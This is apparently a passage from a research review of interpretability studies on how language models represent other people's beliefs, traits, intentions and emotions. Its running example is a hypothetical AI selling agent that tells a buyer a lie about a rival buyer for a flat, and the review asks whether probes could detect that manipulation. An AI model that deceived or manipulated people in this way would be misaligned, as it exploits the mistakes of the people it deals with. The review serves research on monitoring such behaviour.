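Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she isn't looking, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, but someone who cannot separate her view from their own will say she believes it contains almond milk.

In the matching true-belief version, Noor sees the swap and the right answer is almond milk. Researchers use both versions because a model that always named the first milk would pass the false-belief version but fail this one. The story comes from BigToM, a set of test questions that Gandhi and co-authors built from templates in 2023.

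Sahin and colleagues point out that false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model that answers correctly may have memorised the plot. Small changes to a story can also make a model that did well fail. In 2025, Sclar and co-authors searched for stories that are hard for models, and accuracy on them fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Adults also fail some altered versions of these tests, so such failures don't clearly distinguish models from people.

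### Reading two points of view from one network

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for Noor's belief in the attention heads of two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information mainly from those with high weights.

Zhu and colleagues gave the model a story followed by a statement about the milk, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They gave each statement two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether Noor would believe it.

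| Statement | Noor saw the swap | Noor missed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The pitcher contains almond milk" | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
| "The pitcher contains oat milk" | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

They then trained a linear probe on each head for each label. Probes on many heads, especially in the middle layers, accurately predicted whether the statement was true. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The gap makes sense because Noor's label is harder to compute. It equals the truth of the statement if she saw the swap and the opposite if she didn't, so a head has to reflect a combination of two facts. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models that take video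 as well as text also have heads that track a character's belief.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by shifting the outputs of the most informative attention heads along the directions the probes had learned, then asking the model what Noor believed. The table gives Mistral's accuracy. The last column counts the stories for which it got both versions right.

| Direction of the push | False-belief version | True-belief version | Both versions |
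|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Random | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| "Noor believes it" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| "It is false" | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| "Noor believes it and it is false" | 66% | 85% | 58% |

Without steering, Mistral usually gave the true state of the world as Noor's belief. Steering along the combined direction doubled its accuracy on false beliefs, while steering along random directions had no effect, so something along the combined direction affects the answer. Steering along it also helped somewhat on other tasks, such as predicting what Noor would do next.

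The results for DeepSeek are less convincing. The same kind of push raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. DeepSeek became more likely to name the original milk, but not much better at telling when Noor's belief was out of date.

Pushing Mistral towards "Noor believes it" had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about reality overrode it. The direction that worked best marks a mismatch between Noor's belief and the world, and such a mismatch need not involve a person.

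### How wording affects the readings

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the residual stream, the running total of activations at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Even in the smallest model, probes could detect whether the statement was true with 95% accuracy. Noor's view was again harder to detect, with accuracy of about 80% for Llama-2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B. Training a model to follow instructions raised accuracy on Noor's view by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models.

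As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and these stayed at chance. They then varied the prompt in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement about the milk.
- They added a second statement, taken from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story.
- They stated Noor's initial belief outright.

The first three changes generally lowered the probe's accuracy on Noor's view, even though specifying the time should have made the task clearer. The fourth, stating her initial belief, raised it. The unrelated statement arguably makes the task harder, because the probe has to judge one of two statements. But accuracy on whether the statement was true stayed at about 95% or higher under all four changes, so the problem was specific to Noor's view.

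Steering still worked in these models. When Bortoletto and colleagues steered Llama-2 13B Chat with the difference between contrasting answers, the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. On questions about what the character would do, the gain was smaller, from 38% to 54%. A direction can therefore strongly affect behaviour on one set of questions even if random words in the prompt make the belief harder to read. This sensitivity to random words is a problem for monitoring real conversations, which are far messier than the test stories.

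### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a character's belief reaches the point where Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses it, which probes and steering don't show. They used stories simple enough to change one element at a time. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

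When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second". The tags for the characters and containers appear at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34 of 80.
2. It copies the tags for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", which also holds the beer's own tag. By layers 33 to 38, this token carries the information "first character, first container, first drink".
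3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their tags move to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the same tags at "beer" and brings back the tag "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the tag "first drink" to find the word "beer" and gives that as its answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each one, the model makes two copies of the same tag. One copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that information. An attention head connects the two and retrieves the information. This arrangement suits a system that reads a story before the question, because it can label the facts in advance and look them up later.

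The best evidence for the tags comes from a patching experiment by Prakash and colleagues. In the original story, the answer was coffee, the second drink. They wrote another story with new drinks and the order of the characters and containers reversed, so that the answer was tea, the first drink. When they copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original, the model gave an answer that was neither coffee nor tea.

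Researchers copied a model's activations from one story into its processing of another. When they copied activations between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the activations carried the tag "first drink" and the model looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. When they copied activations after layer 56, it answered "tea", because the model had already retrieved that word from the other story. The results were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

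Another lookback accounts for what the characters can see. Asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, the model normally answers "unknown", because Bob has no belief about it. If the prompt adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model answers "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another tag at the sentence about who can see whom, and uses it at later tokens to retrieve information about the person observed.

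Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying only the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were copied. This would be expected if the model was matching a pointer with an address in those layers, because replacing only one of them would leave a mismatch. They think the lookback retrieves the tag of the observed person, in this case Carla, but they call this speculative.

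The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and some also worked on BigToM. In one BigToM example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was about to answer "almond milk", but inserting a pointer from an unrelated story whose answer came first changed the model's output to "oat milk". The directions that carried the pointer in BigToM differed considerably from those in the stories about Bob and Carla, so a probe trained on one kind of story could miss the same mechanism in another. This may be one reason why belief probes are sensitive to wording.

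Nobody in Bob and Carla's story believes anything false. Carla doesn't know what is in the bottle, and answering a question about Bob's bottle only requires remembering who filled what. The experiments explain how a model connects a person with a fact, but only those on BigToM involve a belief that has gone out of date. The mechanism also explains only correct answers, because Prakash and colleagues studied models that scored above 80% and used only stories that these models answered correctly.

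### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

A photograph of the pitcher taken before the swap would be out of date in the same way as Noor's belief, but a photograph has no mind. Psychologists have used such photographs as a control since 1990. A region of the human brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually take this to mean that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds.

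Sahin and colleagues applied the same control to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and went one step further by adding computer code. They wrote matched prompts in three domains:

- In the belief prompts, a character either misses a change or learns of it. For example, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. Other stories concern a friend's hair colour and a library book.
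- In the photograph prompts, a photographer takes a picture before or after the same kind of change, and the question is what the picture shows.
- In the code prompts, a Python program creates a list called a, derives b from it and then changes one element of a. The question is what b contains at that position. If the program wrote `b = a.copy()`, b is a separate list and keeps the old value. If it wrote `b = a`, both names refer to the same list and b shows the new value.

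In each domain, the belief, picture or list either matches the current state of the world or still has its original content after the world has changed. Sahin and colleagues call the second case divergence. They wanted to know which of the model's 1,920 attention heads registered divergence and which registered the answer itself.

Noor's story illustrates how they separated the two. Suppose in one prompt the milk changes from oat to almond and Noor misses the change, while in another it changes from almond to oat and she sees the change. Oat milk is the right answer to both, but her belief is out of date only in the first. The researcher copies the output of one head at the last token of the first prompt into the second. If that head carries the information that her belief is out of date, the model should now look for the original milk in the second story and move towards "almond milk", which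 is wrong for both prompts.

The researcher uses a pair of prompts to find the attention heads that carry the answer. The prompts differ in the type of milk but not in whether Noor's belief is out of date. A third kind of pair changes both.

Sahin and colleagues measured the effects in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Adding 1 to the difference between two logits multiplies the odds of one token over the other by about 2.7. The score for each head was

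s = [f\*(y′) − f\*(y)] − [f(y′) − f(y)]

where y is the right answer to the prompt, y′ is the answer that the patch should produce, and f and f\* are the logits before and after patching. A positive score means that the head's output moved the model towards y′.

The two searches found largely different heads. In the belief prompts, the heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that responded to the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21. Their sum almost perfectly predicted the scores for prompts that changed both divergence and the answer, with a correlation of 0.98. Sahin and colleagues found the same arrangement in Gemma-2-27B-it, where this correlation was 0.99.

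They then compared the scores across domains and found high correlations for both kinds of change. Heads that mattered for beliefs also tended to matter for photographs and code, which is evidence against the model having special machinery for minds.

| Domains compared | Change in divergence | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
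| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A head could matter in all three domains and still do something different in each. To check this, Sahin and colleagues selected 22 heads that responded strongly to divergence in the belief prompts, excluding those that were also among the most responsive to the answer. For each head and domain, they calculated the average difference between the head's outputs on diverged and matching prompts. They then rescaled that difference to the typical length for the domain being tested, so that only its direction could matter, and added it to the head's outputs on other prompts.

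On belief prompts, directions taken from photographs moved the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions did. Directions taken from beliefs moved it by 20.9 logits, and directions from code by 15.6. Reversing the directions reversed the effect. When the researchers gave each head another head's direction, the effect was at most 1 logit.

The comparison should have favoured the belief directions, because Sahin and colleagues chose the heads using belief prompts and tested the belief directions on the prompts used to derive them. The photograph directions still did slightly better. Transfer was weaker elsewhere. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect achieved by the domain's own direction.

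| Prompts tested | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The heads therefore share a signal across domains, but part of what they do seems to depend on the domain.

### Does the signal mark divergence or position?

In the stories, the outdated answer is always the place or colour mentioned first, so heads that seem to detect divergence might only be marking "the first one". Sahin and colleagues tested this in code, where they could move the relevant element and add unrelated text. The divergence heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether b was a copy (0.85) than with any measure of position they tried (at most 0.21). Patching these heads also had a similar effect when the token that supplied the answer was at the same position in both prompts.

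A follow-up experiment used programs that copy a list and then change only the first element of the original, so the copy is out of date as a whole but still correct about the second element. The heads responded to whether the copy as a whole was out of date, even when the element in question had not changed. But their outputs correlated more strongly with one measure of position (0.41) than with divergence (0.29). Sahin and colleagues do not claim that the signal is free of information about position or syntax.

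To see how the signal affects the answer, they also took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts at layer 41. When they subtracted it from false-belief prompts at that layer, the later heads that retrieve the answer attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding it to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect. The signal seems to direct these heads' attention to one location or the other.

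The model's answers changed less than its attention. With the signal added, the model named the old location in 31% of true-belief prompts, but with it subtracted, the model named the current location in only 5% of false-belief prompts. Undoing the changes to the retrieval heads' queries reversed 58% of the shift towards the other answer in true-belief prompts and 21% in false-belief prompts, so redirecting attention is only one of the ways the signal affects the answer.

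### What a belief probe detects

Finding a direction that tracks Noor's false belief, and showing that it affects the model's answers, meets most of the usual standards for identifying a representation. But Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that the same direction might track outdated information in a photograph equally well. The standard controls, shuffled labels and random directions, would not reveal this, because neither tests whether the direction distinguishes a person with outdated information from an object with it.

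Sahin and colleagues did not test the probes from the earlier studies, so those probes may be more specific to minds than the divergence heads. But neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues report a control in which an object, rather than a person, holds the outdated information. In one such control, someone in the story would label the pitcher "oat milk" before the swap. If the probe responds to the label in the same way as to Noor's belief, it detects outdated records of any kind.

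Suppose a company tries to detect manipulation by training a probe to sound an alarm when its selling agent registers that a buyer believes something false about a flat. The alarm might also go off when the agent reads an outdated brochure. Prakash and colleagues hope that understanding the mechanisms behind theory of mind will let researchers recognise it from its "neural fingerprint". But if outdated photographs and Python lists produce the same fingerprint, researchers would also need evidence about whose information is out of date.

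Models may still represent beliefs despite this result. An agent that marks information as outdated and links it to a particular buyer has the information it needs to predict that the buyer will act on it. The agent could exploit the buyer's mistake even if it uses the same mechanism to track outdated brochures. The claim that an agent encodes its counterpart's beliefs therefore depends more on whether it links the information to the right person than on whether the mechanism is specialised for beliefs.

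Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have circuits specific to beliefs. They patched heads only at the last token, so they could have missed earlier processing that works out whether Alice saw the truck move, a step that the photograph and code tasks do not require. Their stories follow three simple templates, so the models could be using a shortcut, although that shortcut would have to be abstract enough to work for Python too. They did not test desires, intentions, beliefs about other people's beliefs, or beliefs that change several times.

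### Do the two accounts conflict?

Prakash and colleagues describe how a model uses tags to find a fact, and Sahin and colleagues describe a signal that favours either the old or the current version of that fact. The accounts are compatible, and both apply to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin and colleagues suggest that they describe parts of one process. In Noor's case, the divergence signal would favour the original milk, and a lookback would then find the words "oat milk". This is still a hypothesis, because Sahin and colleagues did not trace the tags and the divergence signal in the same prompts.

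The accounts differ over what the pointer contains. For Prakash and colleagues it is a tag such as "first drink", while for Sahin and colleagues it is a more abstract role such as "the stored version". In Noor's story, both descriptions fit the oat milk, which is the first milk and the one she remembers. Sahin and colleagues add that with only two possible answers, they cannot distinguish a true pointer from a bias towards one answer.

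Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report evidence for a similar division of labour in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what Anna thought or what was true. They found a small set of directions that held the colour. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of the possible effect. The models stored the colour in those directions without marking it as a belief.

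Another set of directions at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, separated belief from reality. Copying the router's activations from a question about a different object made the model switch its answer from the object's true colour to the colour Anna believed it was, without carrying over the other object's colour. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

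The router that Steele and colleagues found is probably not the divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues found. Steele and colleagues kept the story fixed and changed whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality, whereas Sahin and colleagues always asked about the character's belief, the photograph or the copied list, and changed whether it was out of date. This may explain why Steele and colleagues found separate routers for belief and reality, while Sahin and colleagues could shift answers in both directions by adding or subtracting a single difference. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models also use the router for fictional, counterfactual and past situations, which fits the view that models handle beliefs with general-purpose parts.

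Here too, a probe could read information that did not control the answer. At the token for the colour, a linear probe identified with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the directions at that token that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two, so a researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

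None of these studies involved an agent that had to act on what someone believed, and all the models whose internals they examined date from 2024 or earlier. They also don't show how a model tracks several people who are each mistaken about something different, as a seller might have to with a couple who have heard different things about a flat. A general signal for "out of date" would not be enough, because the model would need to represent who was out of date and about what. Sahin and colleagues propose testing this with stories in which two characters remember different values. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and none of their three models could reliably answer questions when the characters could see one another's actions.

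## Do language models represent what the person they are talking to wants, feels and is like?

A buyer who believes the lie about a rival may still walk away if they don't much want the flat. To predict the buyer's response, the seller also needs to estimate what the buyer wants, which is the term P(w | history) in the planning rule. Researchers have found that language models encode a good deal about the people they talk to, including their age and gender, the kind of reply they hope for and, for a sentence or two at a time, their feelings. Very few researchers have looked for people's goals, and the most direct attempt found little with linear probes.

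### Why predicting text rewards modelling its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a general reason to expect language models to represent information about the person they are talking to. People's beliefs and aims affect what they write. Someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient, for example, will probably go on to make other unusual claims about them. A model that infers what an author is like from the text alone will therefore predict the next words better than one that doesn't.

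Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and didn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for articles by type A authors, it produced statements from set A 89% of the time. The network had learned to tell the types of author apart and write like any of them, without a consistent representation of the encyclopedia's world.

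Andreas cites a 2017 experiment that found something similar with real text. Radford and co-authors trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The value of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and setting that value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Andreas's evidence on desires is weaker. It comes from an experiment in which a prompt describing an author who wanted to answer truthfully raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. The experiment changed the prompt and not the activations, so it shows that models respond to a description of a goal but not how they represent one. Andreas also stresses that all of these findings concern narrow aspects of belief, desire and intention.

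The argument about authors applies to both participants in a conversation. A model that learns from transcripts has to predict what each one writes, and keeping track of both should help it do so. When developers later train it to write only the assistant's side, facts about the user are still useful because a good reply often depends on who is asking.

### Age, gender, education and social status

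Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They could not find enough real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the users' traits from the conversations, and its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

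To read a trait, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its last token. On held-out conversations, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The result for education is a little suspicious, because GPT-4 could not reliably tell a user's education from the text unless the user stated it. The models that wrote the conversations may have left traces of the assigned label that have little to do with education but that a probe can learn.

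An unfinished sentence about the user's age is also similar to a question, so it may prompt the model to make an inference it would not otherwise have made. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's last message, without adding an unfinished sentence. These probes were still 91% to 96% accurate, so the model already represented much of the information without that prompt.

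The second set of probes also worked better for steering the chatbot. The researchers wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the chatbot answer each question twice, pushing its activations in one direction the first time and in the opposite direction the second. They then had GPT-4 match each answer to a kind of user. It matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions with the second set of probes, compared with 80% to 93% with the first.

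Some of the changes affected the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that there were no direct flights. Nothing suggests that the chatbot planned this.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a live conversation, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Although the reading was wrong, it matched how the chatbot was treating him, and that match matters more for predicting an agent's behaviour.

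### Does the probe read the person or the words?

The probe for socioeconomic status predicts that a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" is wealthy. Viegas (2024), who helped design the dashboard, used this example in a talk to ask whether the probe captures an attribute of the user or only of the user's words.

The dashboard's training data could not be used to answer this because, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts*, the language models that wrote those conversations conveyed a user's traits mostly through stereotypes. The researchers instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, so they could vary what users said about themselves separately from the topics discussed. They trained probes only on the users' introductions, which either stated a trait or gave no information. They then applied the probes after one, three and six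 rounds of conversation about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained what users had said about themselves. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% for Llama throughout but fell to 67% for age in OLMo. When users had said nothing about themselves, stereotypical topics shifted the probes' readings towards the matching group, especially for gender and race. In all three models, such topics could override a gender the user had stated. For example, Gemma misidentified a man as a woman after he asked about clothing design.

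These probes were trained only on introductions, so they could not have learned to associate clothing design with women. The association must have come from the model, which represents "this user said she is a woman" and "this user likes clothing design" in partly the same way. The model therefore represents more than the user's words, although such inferences about the person are often wrong.

A model can be wrong about its user, so a researcher has to decide what a probe's reading should match. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research lab Transluce, proposes comparing the reading with the model's "revealed belief", the trait that the model assumes in its later answers. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

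Choi and colleagues trained activation verbalizers on synthetic prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, then tested the 8B model's verbalizer on real conversations with people who had reported their gender. The verbalizer's answer matched the person's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it reproduced some of Llama's mistakes, as an accurate reading of Llama's activations should. The test covered only gender because, for other traits, the researchers couldn't find follow-up questions that revealed Llama's belief without pushing it towards a particular answer.

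The most recent study, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many earlier probes would work badly outside the laboratory. The researchers collected about 58,000 prompts and conversations, nearly half of them from real chatbot use. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of each user, such as gender, income and trust in AI, and trained probes using each model's own answers as labels. For comparison, they trained other probes on prompts in which the user stated the attribute outright. The table gives the range of scores across the three models, where 1 is perfect.

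| Probes trained on | Tested on stated attributes | Tested on collected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attributes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Collected conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the first kind of probe, because the labels for the collected conversations came from the same multiple-choice questions that the second kind was trained on. But a score of 0.99 on artificial prompts is still weak evidence of how well a probe will do on ordinary conversation.

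Holmov and colleagues also developed a better way to steer. They compressed a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers, and trained the compression so that adding the result to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation made it give the same answers about the user. In Llama, steering with this compressed version changed the answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random directions. It also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so it did not isolate a single trait. Altering the intent that Llama attributed to a user changed how often it refused harmful requests, so these representations affect more than answers to questions about the user.

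Most of the compressed version was the same for everyone. In all three models, this common part described a man from Europe with a middle income, no strong politics and harmless intentions. So when a probe reads "male", it may be detecting the model's default rather than anything the model inferred about the person.

### What someone wants from a reply

Someone who shows a friend a finished birdhouse may want to hear that it looks good, or may want to know what is wrong with it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether language models represent this difference, which is closer to a want than age or income is. In each message, the sender shares one of 60 things they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions differ in only one sentence, where the sender either says they are proud of the work and don't usually share it or asks for blunt criticism. Both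 versions then end in exactly the same words.

Kwon trained a linear probe on the activations just before the model would reply. To keep the probe from learning particular phrases, Kwon wrote eight wordings of each intention, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. As a control, Kwon ran the same test on a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but not their order. It scored 48%, no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Probes also reached 100% in the five other models, which came from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families.

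The messages that invited criticism contained an instruction and the others didn't, so the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which every message contained an explicit request for either celebration or criticism. The probes still scored 90% to 100% across four models, compared with 69% for the bag-of-words baseline.

In a harder version, the sender never said what they wanted. The birdhouse was either a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or part of a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes scored 87% to 95%, but the bag-of-words classifier rose to 65%, partly because the messages about birthday presents were worded more warmly. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% for Qwen2.5-3B and only 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is decent evidence that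 Qwen infers an unstated wish rather than just registering a warm tone, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

Kwon also probed versions of Qwen and Llama that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The probes were 99% accurate on stated intentions, which fits Andreas's argument that models get this kind of information from learning to predict text.

All six models represented what the sender wanted, but not all of them acted on it. The table shows how often each model responded to a wish for recognition without offering unwanted feedback, first without steering and then when Kwon steered it towards "wants recognition".

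| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, the representation was accurate even though more than a third of the replies didn't reflect it, so the probe was probably not just detecting whether the coming reply would contain feedback. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe could read the information perfectly at layer 24, but steering had no clear effect until layer 28. A probe that works perfectly at one layer may therefore be reading information that doesn't yet influence the reply.

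Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same length in two models, and none had as large an effect as the original direction. But there is still some doubt about what that direction represents, because steering with it also affected replies to people who had asked for criticism. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these people who received feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. This could be because the models now represented them as wanting recognition, or because the models had merely become reluctant to give feedback. Kwon favours the first explanation because the direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it.

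Probes for another pair of intentions, wanting support with a problem or wanting help solving it, scored 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for the bag-of-words baseline. However, steering along the direction for this pair did no better than steering along random directions. Models seem to represent several kinds of intention, but it is less clear so far how many of them affect behaviour.

### Whose feelings does a model represent?

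Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged Claude's activations over each emotion's stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in unemotional text. This gave one direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

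These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, activations in the later layers moved along the vector for "terrified". The user is cheerful, so the vector is tracking the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood, and a company that used it to monitor how customers feel would misread this user.

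To separate the emotions of two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They calculated vectors for each speaker's emotion, once from the human's turns and once from the assistant's. This gave four sets of vectors, which fell into two groups.

| | Read during the human's turns | Read during the assistant's turns |
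|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets marked "present speaker" were very similar to each other, as were the two marked "other speaker", but the two groups were nearly perpendicular. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced the same pattern. Claude therefore has one set of directions for the feelings of whoever is speaking and another for those of whoever is not, with no set specific to the user. The set that represents the user's feelings changes with each turn.

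While a selling agent writes its reply, the buyer is the other speaker, so a researcher looking for the buyer's anxiety should use the other-speaker vectors. The vectors from the stories resemble the present-speaker ones and would largely miss it. The other-speaker vectors also seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react, so a reading of "angry" may partly reflect the coming response to the anger.

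Both sets of vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, rather than keeping a lasting record of how someone feels. For example, if a text says that one friend is calm and another is upset, a later "her" that refers to the calm friend reactivates the vector for "calm". Claude can evidently look up the emotion when needed, much as Llama looked up a character's belief in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues.

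Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a record of a character's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers think that if Claude keeps a lasting record, it is either non-linear or stored in a form that attention can retrieve when needed. A probe that finds no anxiety at a given token therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the buyer's anxiety.

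Steering Claude with the "blissful" emotion vector while it read the name of an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and steering with the "hostile" vector made it less likely. These experiments used the vectors from the stories, so they don't show that Claude's representation of another person's feelings guides how it treats that person.

### Why traits, intentions and feelings are not goals

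Suppose two buyers have the same age and income, feel equally nervous, and both want a straight answer about the price. One needs to live near a school, while the other wants an investment. The story about a rival buyer may frighten the first into making an offer but have no effect on the second. Every probe described so far could give the same readings for both buyers, although the planning rule would treat them differently.

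A goal is distinctive because it predicts choices when circumstances change. If the school moved across town, the first buyer would lose interest in the flat, but the second might not. Andreas similarly describes a desire as closely tied to what a person does but independent of what the person has observed. A person's intention in sending one message is narrower than a goal, and a feeling may last no longer than a sentence.

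An agent can still use a person's traits as a proxy for their goals. If most young buyers in some market were in a hurry, an agent that represented only age could tailor its false claims to buyers fairly well without estimating what each one wanted. A researcher who found the representation of age and showed that it affected the agent's choices might mistake it for a model of the buyer's goals.

### Direct tests of goals and preferences

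Few researchers have tried to read a person's goals or preferences from a language model's activations. The closest attempt is *Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which used written negotiations between pairs of people over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each participant received an order of preference for these items before negotiating (*NegotiationToM*, 2024), so researchers know what each person wanted, whatever that person said.

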